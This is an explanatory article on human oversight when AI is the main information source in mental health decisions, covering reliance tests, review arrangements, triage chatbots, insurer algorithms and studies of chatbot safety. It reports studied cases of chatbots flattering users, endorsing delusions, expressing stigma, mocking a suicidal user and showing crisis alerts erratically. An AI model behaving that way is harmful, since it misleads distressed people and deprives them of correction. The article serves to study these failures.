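# Human control when AI is the main source of information in mental health decisions

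## What does it mean for AI to be the main source of information in a mental health decision?

Mental health decisions include whether to see a doctor, start a medicine, pay for a course of therapy or wait. The information behind these decisions has traditionally come from the patient, people close to the patient and clinicians' notes. Software now supplies some of that information, and occasionally nearly all of it. In a survey of 1,343 American adults in February and March, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 16% had used AI tools in the past year for information or advice about their mental health, and 7% had used AI to help them decide whether to seek professional care.

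AI is the main source of information when a decision is based mostly on its output. How much this matters depends on how far the output determined the decision and whether anyone could have corrected it. People often treat these as the same question. For example, a clinic may have a doctor sign every AI recommendation even though nobody there would notice a wrong one.

### One decision from start to finish

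Suppose Anna, who is thirty-four, has felt low for about a month. She types into an app that she sleeps badly, enjoys nothing and has trouble concentrating at work. The app returns an assessment of "mild depression", self-help exercises and a suggestion to check again in four weeks. Somebody then decides whether she starts the exercises, sees a doctor or waits. Anna also gave birth four months ago. The app had no question about this and she did not think to mention it, but a doctor would want to know, because depression after childbirth can call for different and quicker care.

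In many newer products, the software that interprets Anna's words is a large language model. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it produces a reply by repeating that prediction. Further training steers it towards answers that people rate as helpful. This process does not guarantee that what it writes is true, and a false sentence about depression can be as well phrased as a correct one. Some systems now search the web and work through problems in steps, which removes some errors, but a web search will not reveal the birth that Anna did not mention.

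The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing from the American regulator of medicines and medical devices to its outside advisers, says that such products may confabulate (invent details), give biased or inappropriate content, or leave out important medical information. A year earlier, the advisers had pointed out that the outputs are probabilistic, so the same description can get a different answer on another day, and that their human-sounding manner can lead users to rely on them too much.

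### The four places AI can occupy

Suppose Anna takes the assessment to her doctor, who talks with her for half an hour, reads her record, which includes the birth, and hears from her sister. The AI output is one input among several. On a busier day, the same doctor has six minutes, reads the summary, and agrees with it without reading the record open on the screen. Other information is available, but the decision is based mostly on the AI output, which makes it the main source.

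Now suppose an employee of Anna's insurer must approve or refuse ten sessions of therapy, and the only information they see about her is a severity score from the app. The AI is then the employee's sole input. If the insurer's system instead refuses the sessions automatically whenever the score falls below a threshold, the software is the decider.

The output could be identical in all four versions, so a description of the software alone will not reveal which place it occupies.

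The case where Anna decides by herself is slightly awkward. She knows how she feels, so the AI is not her sole input under the strict definition. But she typed those feelings into the app, and if she asks nobody else, the app gives her the only outside assessment of them. That makes it a strong primary source for her.

Surveys only hint at which place AI most often has in these decisions. Among the people in KFF's poll who had used AI for their mental health, 42% followed up with a mental health professional. That figure comes from 234 respondents and has a margin of error of 8 points, and those who did not follow up may have talked to a friend or needed no treatment. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), which covers physical and mental health together, reports that more than half of recent users consult AI before or after seeing a doctor. These users had another source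 of information, but this finding doesn't show whether the doctor or the chatbot had more influence on their decisions.

### A test for reliance

Two questions separate the four places. What else did the decider know about the case? And would a different output have changed the decision?

If the decider knew nothing else, the AI was the sole input. If the decider had other facts but would have gone whichever way the output pointed, it was the primary source. If the other facts would have carried the decision anyway, it was one input among several. Where no person decides there is nobody to put the questions to, and the software is the decider. (Statutes define reliance in terms of their own.)

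A single case is weak evidence on the second question, because even a minor input can change the result when the rest of the evidence is evenly balanced. Looking at a series of cases is more informative, as is asking how wrong the AI's output would have had to be before the other facts outweighed it.

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, use a related test, under which the AI caused a decision if the decision would have been different without it. They illustrate this with made-up figures for clinicians who read scans for cancer. The AI corrects a wrong verdict in 11.5% of cases and changes a right verdict to a wrong one in 8%. In the remaining 80.5%, the clinician reaches the same verdict with or without the AI. A record of how often clinicians accept an AI's advice would not separate the cases where it changed the verdict from those where it didn't. *Measuring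 and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same objection to experiments that treat acceptance as reliance, because some of the people who accepted the advice already agreed with it.

The paper calls that treatment an approximation. The agreement rate, the share of AI recommendations that a reviewer accepts, therefore measures neither reliance nor accuracy.

Lehner and Yeo's comparison with no AI can also miss false reassurance. Suppose Anna had no plan to see a doctor, read "mild depression" in the app and stayed at home. She would have stayed at home without the app too, so by their test the AI caused nothing. But she would have gone if the app had advised her to see a doctor that week. Comparing the app's output with a different output captures this effect, which matters because a common harm in mental health is that people don't get help.

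Independent information means facts that reach the decider by a route other than the AI, but the AI can still influence how those facts are gathered. A doctor who reads "mild depression" before interviewing Anna, for example, may choose questions to fit that label. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, ask whether the person could have formed the same judgement by independent means. Their example of someone who could not is a clinician overseeing an intensive care alarm system who, after long use, judges danger much as the system scores it, even when overriding it. This is subtler than automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence.

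### Who decides, and what the product is for

In Anna's case, the decision may fall to Anna, her doctor, her insurer or the company that runs the app. Device regulators have mostly considered the first two. IMDRF (2025), the international forum of medical device regulators, lists lay people, nurses and other licensed professionals, general practitioners and specialists as the intended users of medical software. The list leaves out insurers and the companies that run apps, although either can act on a score.

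A maker can also change who makes the decision by changing the product's labeled use. The FDA asked its advisers to imagine a therapy program, built on a language model, that a clinician prescribes to an adult with diagnosed major depression. The maker then considers selling it without a prescription to people who have the diagnosis. A third version would diagnose and treat people whom no clinician has assessed, and a fourth would do the same for several conditions involving sadness. The conversation might hardly differ between versions, even though the last two involve no clinician in the decision.

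People can use a product for something other than its intended purpose. Under US device law, the intended use is the objective intent of those legally responsible for the labelling, which their statements, the product's design or the way they distribute it may show. Most mental health apps are general wellness products that the FDA has neither reviewed nor authorised. Anna's app may be one of them, sold as a mood diary, but she used it to decide whether she needed a doctor. A wrong answer can do her the same harm however the company describes the app.

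### What a human reviewer can do, and when

Human control exists when a competent person can understand, change or stop the AI's output in time to affect what happens. Organisations involve people in several ways, some of which do not give them this control.

| Arrangement | What it means | In Anna's case |
|---|---|---|
| Review before effect | A person approves each output before anyone acts on it | A nurse reads Anna's messages and her record, then releases or changes the plan |
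| Review after the fact | A person checks all outputs, or a sample, once they have taken effect | A psychologist reads her conversation on Friday, four days after she began the exercises |
| Escalation | The system hands the case to a person at a set warning sign or at the user's request | Anna asks for a human and the app connects her to a counsellor |
| Autonomous operation | The output takes effect without a person seeing the case | The app starts the plan and takes her off the waiting list for therapy |
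| Nominal review | A person signs off without the time, information or authority to change the result | The nurse has twenty seconds and sees only the words "mild depression" |

To an observer, the nurse in the last row looks the same as the nurse in the first. Baum and Laux describe a mandatory approval as a gate, where nothing proceeds until the person acts, and a veto as a switch, where the process runs unless the person intervenes. They argue that an alert person with a working switch can give better protection than one who opens the gate by habit. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which builds on their scheme, concludes that a gate opened by habit "supplies no oversight at all".

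The word "autonomous" on a product does not reliably show which arrangement applies. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which classifies AI for the codes that describe medical services in the United States, has three autonomous levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a clinician must accept or reject it, which is review before effect. At Level II, the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it begins, for instance through an alert. At Level III, the software starts the action, and it continues unless a clinician steps in. If nobody reads the alerts at Level II, Anna's case is handled in autonomous operation, regardless of what is in the documentation.

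Whether a review comes before or after a decision is released matters more than how quickly it happens. Baum and Laux count a weekly review as timely if the organisation holds back its decisions until the review is over, whereas a check one minute after release comes too late for that decision. In mental health care, a late review can still allow some repair. The psychologist who reads Anna's conversation on Friday cannot undo the four days, but can phone her if the company has given somebody that job.

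Escalation has a different weakness. It usually depends on the software to recognise the cases it has misjudged. IMDRF describes "conditionally autonomous" software that handles normal findings itself and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. If the software files a serious case as normal, no clinician sees it. This could happen with Anna's "mild depression", since the conversation never included the fact that would have raised concern. With general chatbots, the user may be the only reviewer. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes, their providers warn that the system can make mistakes and recommend that users check what matters.

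### Why mental health differs from other medicine

Checking an AI's information is harder in mental health care than in most of medicine. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Daniel Barron contrasts trained judgement, where clinicians gather and interpret the evidence themselves, with decisions based on external measurements. A cardiologist can adjust a drug based on a blood pressure reading, while a psychiatrist depends much more on tone of voice, posture and what the patient says. Barron expects speech analysis and passive monitoring to eventually provide more measurements.

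Little in the diagnostic criteria for major depression can be measured. According to *Beyond the Heart*, an article on depression in heart surgery, a diagnosis requires at least five symptoms from a list, including low mood or loss of interest. Clinicians establish both from the patient's own report or from what other people observe. A weight change of more than 5% in a month is one of the few items with a numerical threshold.

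Laboratory tests can help rule out some physical causes of low mood, but none in routine use confirms depression. The American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the diagnostic criteria, is considering how to include biological markers in future editions. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *APA explores biomarkers’ potential to reshape mental health diagnosis*, the association's January 2026 paper acknowledged that such markers lack validation for routine use. In June 2026, Jentsch, Burger and colleagues were still investigating whether a panel of blood and urine markers could diagnose depression, in *Feasibility of diagnosing major depressive disorder*.

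So when software misreads Anna, a test result is unlikely to reveal the error. The correction has to come from another conversation, an old record or a relative who has noticed something. These sources are slow and expensive, and an organisation saves money on them when it brings in the software. They are also not fully independent of each other. If Anna plays down her symptoms to the app, she may play them down to the nurse as well.

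Depression can also affect how a person judges the AI's answer. Its diagnostic criteria include a sense of worthlessness and an impaired ability to think, concentrate or make decisions. Someone who feels undeserving of help may accept "mild" with relief and look no further. A person can meet the criteria without either symptom, and many people with depression judge their own state well, so this is not a reason to take the decision away from Anna. But while she is ill, she may be less able than usual to notice that the assessment does not fit the facts, even though she has the best access to them.

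## Which decisions about mental health care does AI already shape?

Anna decides whether to look for help, a service decides how to handle her intake, clinicians judge her risk and choose a treatment, and an insurer may decide whether to pay. AI already supplies information for all these decisions, although the term covers different kinds of software, from chatbots to rules that search insurance claims.

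### Whether to seek help

At this stage, usually only the user sees the output. Estimates of how many people use chatbots this way depend heavily on who conducts the survey and how they ask. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report that 15% of American adults use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people in June. That figure covers every kind of health problem, whereas KFF's 7% was for professional mental health care alone.

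Use of AI chatbots for mental health is growing quickly among people aged 12 to 21. In November 2025 RAND, a research institute, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,009 of them whether they had sought advice from AI chatbots when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. According to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026), 19.2% had done so, up from 13.1% in the previous survey. The Washington Times (2026) puts this at roughly 8.2 million young people, most of whom told nobody. The question's wording is broad enough to include a teenager who asked how to cope with a row at school.

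*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026) reports the highest figure. In its online survey of 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49, conducted in October 2025, 35% said they used generative AI or chatbots to "discuss or deal with" their mental health concerns on at least one day in a typical week. KFF's poll found lower rates even though it asked about any use in the past year, with 28% of adults under 30 and 18% of those aged 30 to 49 having used AI for their mental health. The difference probably comes from Ueda's sample. Participants were recruited from a commercial panel with an invitation that mentioned mental health, and 70% of them had at some time seen a mental health professional. KFF's sample was nationally representative, so its figures are a better estimate of how many people use AI for their mental health.

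In Ueda's survey, 28% of the 511 AI users who had ever seen a professional said they now went less often, 14% more often and 57% about as often as before. But among those still in treatment, 16% said they went less often and 26% more often. Most of the reported decline therefore came from people who were no longer in treatment, and they may have stopped for reasons unrelated to AI. About half of the 83 heaviest users said they went less often. This group is small, but the finding is worrying because people who had thought about suicide in the past year were more likely to be heavy users.

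About eight in ten adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, according to a PBS review of several national polls, so the polls don't show a general move away from doctors. A small group could still be consulting professionals less often without changing that total much. In KFF's poll, 16% of all adults under 30 had used AI for mental health advice and had not followed up with a professional.

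Some of these people had little else available. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured ones to have used AI for their mental health (30% against 14%). Among people under 30 who had used AI for any health question, 38% gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment as a major reason. For some, the alternative to a chatbot may have been no advice at all. But Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* reports that, of 353 users surveyed in September 2025, 74% had someone else to talk to about their mental health and 17% did not. Those 74% may not have consulted that person about the chatbot's answer, so the figure is at best an upper limit on how many users have a second opinion.

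Companies also sell chatbots made for mental health. Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It* cites industry estimates of more than 100. General tools still seem to dominate. Three times as many of Ueda's respondents said they usually turn to generative AI as to mental health chatbots. The specialised products differ a good deal in how close they are to professional care. Headspace's Ebb coaches users and directs them to the company's content, while Lyra Health offers its chatbot only to patients who are in therapy on its platform.

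The same article describes Eri Petherbridge, a psychology student who was seeing a therapist three times a week when the therapist suggested a chatbot for support between sessions. She settled on two mental health bots and now has therapy less often. Her therapist sometimes disagrees with the bots' analysis. People who use the bots alone don't have this check, and her therapist has fewer chances to provide it now that they meet less often.

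### Intake and triage

Once Anna decides to ask for help, software may collect her story before a clinician does. In England, she could refer herself to NHS Talking Therapies, the public service for anxiety and depression, through a chatbot on its web page called Limbic Access. About 40% of NHS Talking Therapies services use the chatbot, according to *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), guidance from NICE, the body that evaluates treatments and technology for the NHS. Its maker, Limbic, now claims 45% of services and more than 500,000 patients.

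The chatbot checks that Anna is eligible and asks for her details and symptoms. It gives her standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and daily functioning. A machine learning model then estimates her most likely problems and adds questionnaires for specific anxiety disorders where it is uncertain. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the report that reaches the clinician. It gives the patient's risk level first, then the main and secondary problems the AI inferred, the help the patient expects, her symptom scores and the problem she considers most important. If she indicates a high immediate risk, the chatbot directs her to emergency services and alerts the mental health service.

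A clinician then assesses her. The service's national manual says that staff should not assign a problem descriptor, the label that sums up what the patient is being treated for, until after a full clinician-led assessment. Limbic Access can suggest descriptors, but NICE left that function out of its evaluation. NICE also expects services to spend any time saved on better assessments, without cutting face-to-face time. The fact that Anna recently gave birth could come up in the interview.

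With other kinds of referral, the clinician often starts with little more than administrative details and a few lines of free text. The AI report contains more information, which helps the clinician prepare but leaves them with little to check it against before the interview. Mircea and colleagues, several of whom work for Limbic, surveyed 131 clinicians in nine services, who rated assessments as easier and less stressful when they had the report. The tasks they rated included identifying a diagnosis. This can feel easier because the report is right or because it has already suggested an answer, and the survey could not show which was the case.

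Results for patients look encouraging but have a similar weakness. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* summarises a comparison in which patients who used Limbic Access waited less, dropped out less and recovered more often than those who came through traditional assessment. The evidence is observational, and people who refer themselves through a chatbot may differ from people who don't. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* also discloses that some of its authors developed and sold the product. NICE has recommended that the tool be used for three years while the company gathers more evidence, including on how the tool affects clinicians' decisions.

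Software can make some intake decisions by itself. Wysa Digital Referral Assistant immediately directs people elsewhere if their age or their GP's location makes them ineligible. The rules are simple, but a patient who enters the wrong GP surgery could be turned away before a clinician sees the case.

### Detection of suicide risk

Some systems flag people who have not asked for help. The US Department of Veterans Affairs does this in its health system through a programme called REACH VET. Every month, a statistical model estimates patients' suicide risk from their health records, and the programme flags those in the top 0.1% at each facility. A coordinator passes the names to the patients' clinicians, who are expected to review each patient's care and get in touch.

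A flag means that the patient ranks high among others at the same facility, not that they are in danger that day, so the clinician has to find out more. The health record is a limited check because the model already uses it. Most of the independent information comes from knowing the patient and talking to them. The flag influences whom the clinician calls more than what happens after the call. If the model misses somebody, the programme prompts no call, and that person's safety depends on ordinary screening and on clinicians noticing the risk themselves.

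Research on similar models supports using them alongside conversation. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care clinicians, describes a study of more than 120,000 patient encounters by Wilimitis and colleagues. Detection was best when the researchers combined face-to-face screening with a model that used health records. The guide also cites a review of 41 studies in which such models performed variably but often well, but calls their clinical efficacy uncertain. Even an accurate ranking of patients makes them safer only if clinicians respond to it in ways that help.

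### What treatment to receive

AI mostly influences the choice of treatment indirectly. If the intake report leads a clinician to settle on social anxiety when the main problem is depression, Anna may start the wrong course of therapy. NICE hopes that better information will instead help clinicians identify the right treatment pathway.

Other tools advise on medication. The guide *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* describes software that helps select an antidepressant using a patient's clinical history and genetic data, and a product that ranks psychiatric drugs by how likely the patient is to respond. It warns that few studies have checked whether such tools are useful outside the settings where their makers developed them. The prescriber also has the interview, the record of earlier treatment and the patient's wishes, which can matter more than the ranking. In the guide's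 own case, a 27-year-old woman's depression and anxiety scores have risen, but she fears side effects and wants therapy, not a higher dose of her antidepressant. Ranking drugs by likely response would not settle what to do for her. One approved pilot allows software to renew psychiatric prescriptions itself, which removes much of the prescriber's opportunity to weigh what the patient says and how earlier treatment went.

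### Whether an insurer pays

Insurers have applied algorithms to mental health care since well before the current chatbots. ProPublica (2024) reconstructed one such system, ALERT, from company documents, court records and interviews with former employees. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, used it through the subsidiary that manages its mental health coverage. ALERT's algorithms, which at one point numbered more than 50, searched claims and clinical data for unusual patterns. Therapy twice a week for six weeks or more than 20 sessions in six months could trigger it. It flagged up to 15% of patients in outpatient treatment.

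The output went to a "care advocate", a licensed practitioner who phoned the therapist and asked scripted questions about whether the treatment was necessary. If the answers did not satisfy the advocate, the case went to a psychologist, who could stop the coverage. Two people therefore reviewed a flagged case before coverage was refused, and the therapist's account gave them information independent of the flag. But the psychologist's review usually lasted less than 12 minutes, and in that time the therapist had to show a "clear and compelling" reason to continue. Regulators alleged that the company paid bonuses for productivity and pushed advocates to get treatment changed or refer the therapist for further review in 20% of their cases.

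New York and federal investigators found that UnitedHealth had denied claims for more than 34,000 therapy sessions in New York between 2013 and 2020. Their court filings did not specifically address whether the denials met medical guidelines, so the number of wrong denials is unknown. UnitedHealth denied the allegations. In 2021 it agreed to stop using ALERT to limit or deny care, but only in plans under New York or federal jurisdiction.

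ALERT began as a way to find patients at risk of suicide or substance use, but the company later used it to find excessive therapy. Frequent sessions can be a sign of serious illness, so an algorithm that flags high use will tend to pick out people who need a lot of care, as well as any who are getting too much.

ProPublica reported that by 2024 a successor programme was flagging up to 10% of cases and using nearly the same script. The company says the new programme is separate and complies with the law, and that one category of its reviews is voluntary and cannot lead to a denial. In other reviews, advocates left messages warning therapists that if they did not reply, the case would go to peer review for a decision based on "the information available". The reviewer may then have little besides the data that produced the flag.

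Insurers are also starting to pay for AI care. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, is testing a payment model called ACCESS for conditions including depression and anxiety. Hindustan Times reports that it is open to companies that offer mental health chatbots, such as Headspace. According to Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*, it has 150 participants and runs from 5 July 2026 to June 2036. A participant receives full payment in the first period only if at least half of its patients meet all the required outcome targets.

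A participating company needs a physician as clinical director, accountable for quality, safety and oversight, according to Manatt's *ACCESS Unlocked*, but that physician may not read each patient's conversations. The patient's own clinician can add independent information, since Medicare pays clinicians to review the company's updates and act on them. Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’* puts that payment at about $30 per review, capped at around $100 a year for each patient and group of conditions, or about three reviews.

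The pilot may eventually provide better evidence than the surveys. According to the *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a small share of people who try to enrol may be randomly assigned to a control group. But the comparison will test the payment model as a whole, and many of the participating companies do not rely on chatbots.

### Where each system sits in the decision

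The placements below describe typical use.

| System and decision | Who receives the output | What else they know | Place of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot: whether to seek help | The user | Their own feelings, and what others tell them if asked | Primary source for people who consult nobody else |
| Mental health bot used during therapy: how to cope between sessions | The user | The therapist's view | One input among several |
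| Limbic Access: what problem the patient has | The assessing clinician | A full interview | One input among several |
| Wysa's eligibility check: whether the referral goes ahead | The patient | No clinician sees the case first | Decider, on age and GP location only |
| REACH VET: whom to contact about suicide risk | A coordinator, then the treating clinician | The record and any knowledge of the patient | Primary source |
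| REACH VET: what care to offer afterwards | The treating clinician | The above and a conversation with the patient | One input among several |
| Drug-ranking software: which medicine to try | The prescriber | The interview, past treatment and the patient's wishes | One input among several |
| ALERT: whose therapy to question | A care advocate | Little until the therapist answers the phone | Decider |
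| ALERT and its successor: whether to stop paying | A reviewing psychologist | The therapist's account, if there is one | Primary source, close to sole input if the therapist does not respond |

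## What happens when the user is the only person who checks the answer?

If Anna consults only her app, she has to decide what to tell it, work out what its reply means and judge whether the reply is right. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others go well. Anna might understand "mild depression" perfectly and think it over sensibly, but the assessment would still be unreliable because she never mentioned the birth. She may also be ill while she does all this, and the software tends to agree with her. A nurse would ask about things she had left out and could disagree with her.

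### People using chatbots, and chatbots alone

The best evidence on the first two steps comes from general medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which a patient at home must decide whether and how to get medical care. All three agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

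Participants read one or two scenarios and answered as though they were the patient, choosing what to do and naming the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers.

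When the researchers gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, so the chatbots did not measurably improve that decision. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

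The results for relevant conditions show where the information went missing.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions it while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names it in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

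The first drop happened because the models did not get all the necessary information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant's first message gave only part of it. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. Participants probably did not know which facts mattered, a problem doctors address by asking questions. Forgetfulness and embarrassment are unlikely to explain much of the missing information, because participants had the scenario in writing. Some participants also narrowed the conversation, for instance by asking whether stress could be the cause.

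The second drop came after a model had already given a correct answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A user also sees only one conversation. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that the advice varied so much. But some participants steered a conversation away from a mistake, and one held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions, so users can sometimes act as a check.

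These percentages should not be applied to depression, because the participants were role-playing without the distress of a real illness, and the models date from 2024. But both kinds of failure could easily occur in a conversation about mental health, where there is rarely a measurement to make up for what the user leaves out. Newer models very likely score higher on their own than these three did, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores will help real users. A model that asked better questions might reduce the first drop but not the second.

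### Judging the answer while unwell

Anna's low mood may affect how she judges "mild", but she could still change her mind if a friend pointed out that she had just had a baby. The problem is more basic for someone with a delusion, a false belief held firmly against the evidence, because a chatbot's answer will look correct to them if it accepts the belief. Providers ask users to check what matters, but this cannot work when the illness affects what the user believes about that matter.

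The software would need to contradict the user, and language models are often bad at this. Researchers call the tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. Nick Haber of Stanford said in a Hindustan Times article that the problem comes from designing AI systems to be helpful, whereas therapists need to be able to push back.

Haber was one of the researchers behind the best-known test of this problem, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025). They first reviewed ten clinical guidelines and therapy manuals to establish what good therapists do. Among other things, therapists should not go along with delusions or enable suicidal thoughts. A psychiatrist on the team then wrote ten short messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions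 and compulsions. Some messages only hinted at the danger, so a system that answered the literal question would miss it.

Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models stayed below 80% overall, even though the researchers gave them a summary of the guidelines to follow. The models responded appropriately to nearly all the messages suggesting mania and about 80% of those suggesting suicidal thoughts, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model did so for only about 45% of those suggesting delusions. When a message stated one delusion as fact, every model asked the person to say more, and none corrected the belief.

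Five chatbots marketed for therapy or support did worse, giving appropriate answers about 50% of the time. One replied as though the delusion were true. This part of the study is weaker because each bot answered only ten messages. Still, it suggests that a therapeutic name or setting is no evidence of safer replies, since the only bot from a dedicated therapy platform scored lowest, at around 40%.

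The researchers also found that models expressed stigma when given descriptions of fictional people and asked questions such as whether they would work closely with the person described. When the person had a mental health condition, GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time, and the largest version of Llama 3.1 did so 75% of the time. Neither model did so for a person with everyday troubles. This is weaker evidence of harm than the replies to delusions, because survey answers may not predict how a model treats someone in conversation.

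### What newer models have changed

Moore later led a larger study with a different design, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). It used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The researchers replayed 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each and had newer models write the next reply at every turn. Another language model then judged whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or telling users that their ideas have grand significance.

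Delusional replies made up 86.2% of the original chatbots' answers. The researchers had deliberately picked harmful conversations, so any new attempt was likely to look better. When they ran GPT-4o again, the figure was 50.3%, which is a fairer baseline. For GPT-5.4, it was 15.6%. GPT-5.4 also encouraged or assisted harm in under 1% of replies, and discouraged harm in 63.2%, compared with 25.0% in the original conversations.

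This evidence suggests that the 2025 result for delusions is out of date for newer GPT models, and that GPT-4o's poor score should no longer be taken to represent chatbots in general. Other results have held up better. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave delusional replies in 64.1% of cases, and one version of Grok 4.20 did so in about 70%. GPT-5.4 gave sycophantic replies about 21% of the time, roughly the same rate as the much older GPT-4 Turbo. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal or romantic bond with the user more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%). So a user cannot assume that a newer or larger model will disagree when it should.

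Long conversations made several of these behaviours more common. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% once the researchers added 350 earlier messages. People who rely most on a chatbot will tend to have the longest conversations, so a short test could make a product look safer than it is for the users at greatest risk.

The individual percentages are less certain than their decimals suggest, because the judging model agreed only moderately with human annotators, with an accuracy of 77.9%. The percentages also do not show how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because Moore and colleagues chose conversations that had already gone wrong.

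A chatbot can also recognise a crisis and still reply badly. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a conversation between a chatbot with a "Therapist" persona and a middle-aged man with suicidal thoughts. The evaluators counted the risk as recognised, yet the bot mocked his drinking and spoke of his family's disappointment. Grok 4.3 was warm towards an elderly widow but treated her wish to die as normal. These examples were selected as failures, so they don't show how often such replies occur, but they do show why a count of recognised crises can be misleading.

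### The ChatGPT Health test

A product can include a safeguard that does not depend on the user's judgement. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer health questions, can display a "Help is available" banner with the number of the American suicide and crisis line. Between 9 and 11 January, within days of the launch, researchers at the New York hospital system Mount Sinai tested the banner and the product's triage advice on how urgently to seek care.

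In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the banner with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. They wrote each scenario with and without clinical data such as laboratory results, and ran each version 16 times with small changes to the person's background and circumstances. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 runs. Healthcare Brew (2026) counted four of the 14 versions as triggering it, but one of those four triggered it in only two of its 16 runs.

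In one scenario, where a person had thought of a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 runs without clinical data and in none of the 16 runs with the data, although the danger was the same. The banner never appeared in 32 runs about a sleep-deprived new parent with suicidal thoughts. That scenario is uncomfortably close to Anna's situation, although she has not reported suicidal thoughts.

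The banner seems to have appeared erratically. It appeared in 23 of 32 runs about passive suicidal thoughts (a wish to be dead without a plan to act) after an antidepressant had failed, but in only two of 32 runs of the other scenario with passive thoughts. These results only partly support what Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), that the alerts were inverted, appearing more reliably when the risk was lower. Erratic alerts are still a problem, since a user who sees no banner may take its absence as reassurance.

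ChatGPT Health's written advice was better than its display of the crisis line. Two psychiatric scenarios, one involving passive suicidal thoughts and the other a first episode of psychosis, each had a single correct triage level. In 64 runs, the advice was not urgent enough once and too urgent 11 times. So the product could tell someone to see a doctor within two days and still fail to display the crisis line.

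Most news coverage focused on a different finding, that the product rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. This figure comes from 64 runs on two physical conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and has little to do with mental health. A smaller finding may matter more to people like Anna. In borderline medical cases, ChatGPT Health's advice shifted in 13.3% of runs when the message included a reassuring comment, compared with 3.3% without one. According to Heise's *ChatGPT Health*, the comment was that friends did not find the symptoms worrying, and the advice then often became less urgent. If Anna's sister had told her that all new mothers are tired, Anna might have passed that on, and the app's answer could have reflected her sister's view while seeming to be a second opinion.

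### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI objected that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of real performance. It had also said that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The company told OPB that an earlier study used an older version of ChatGPT and that some of the problems had since been corrected (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026).

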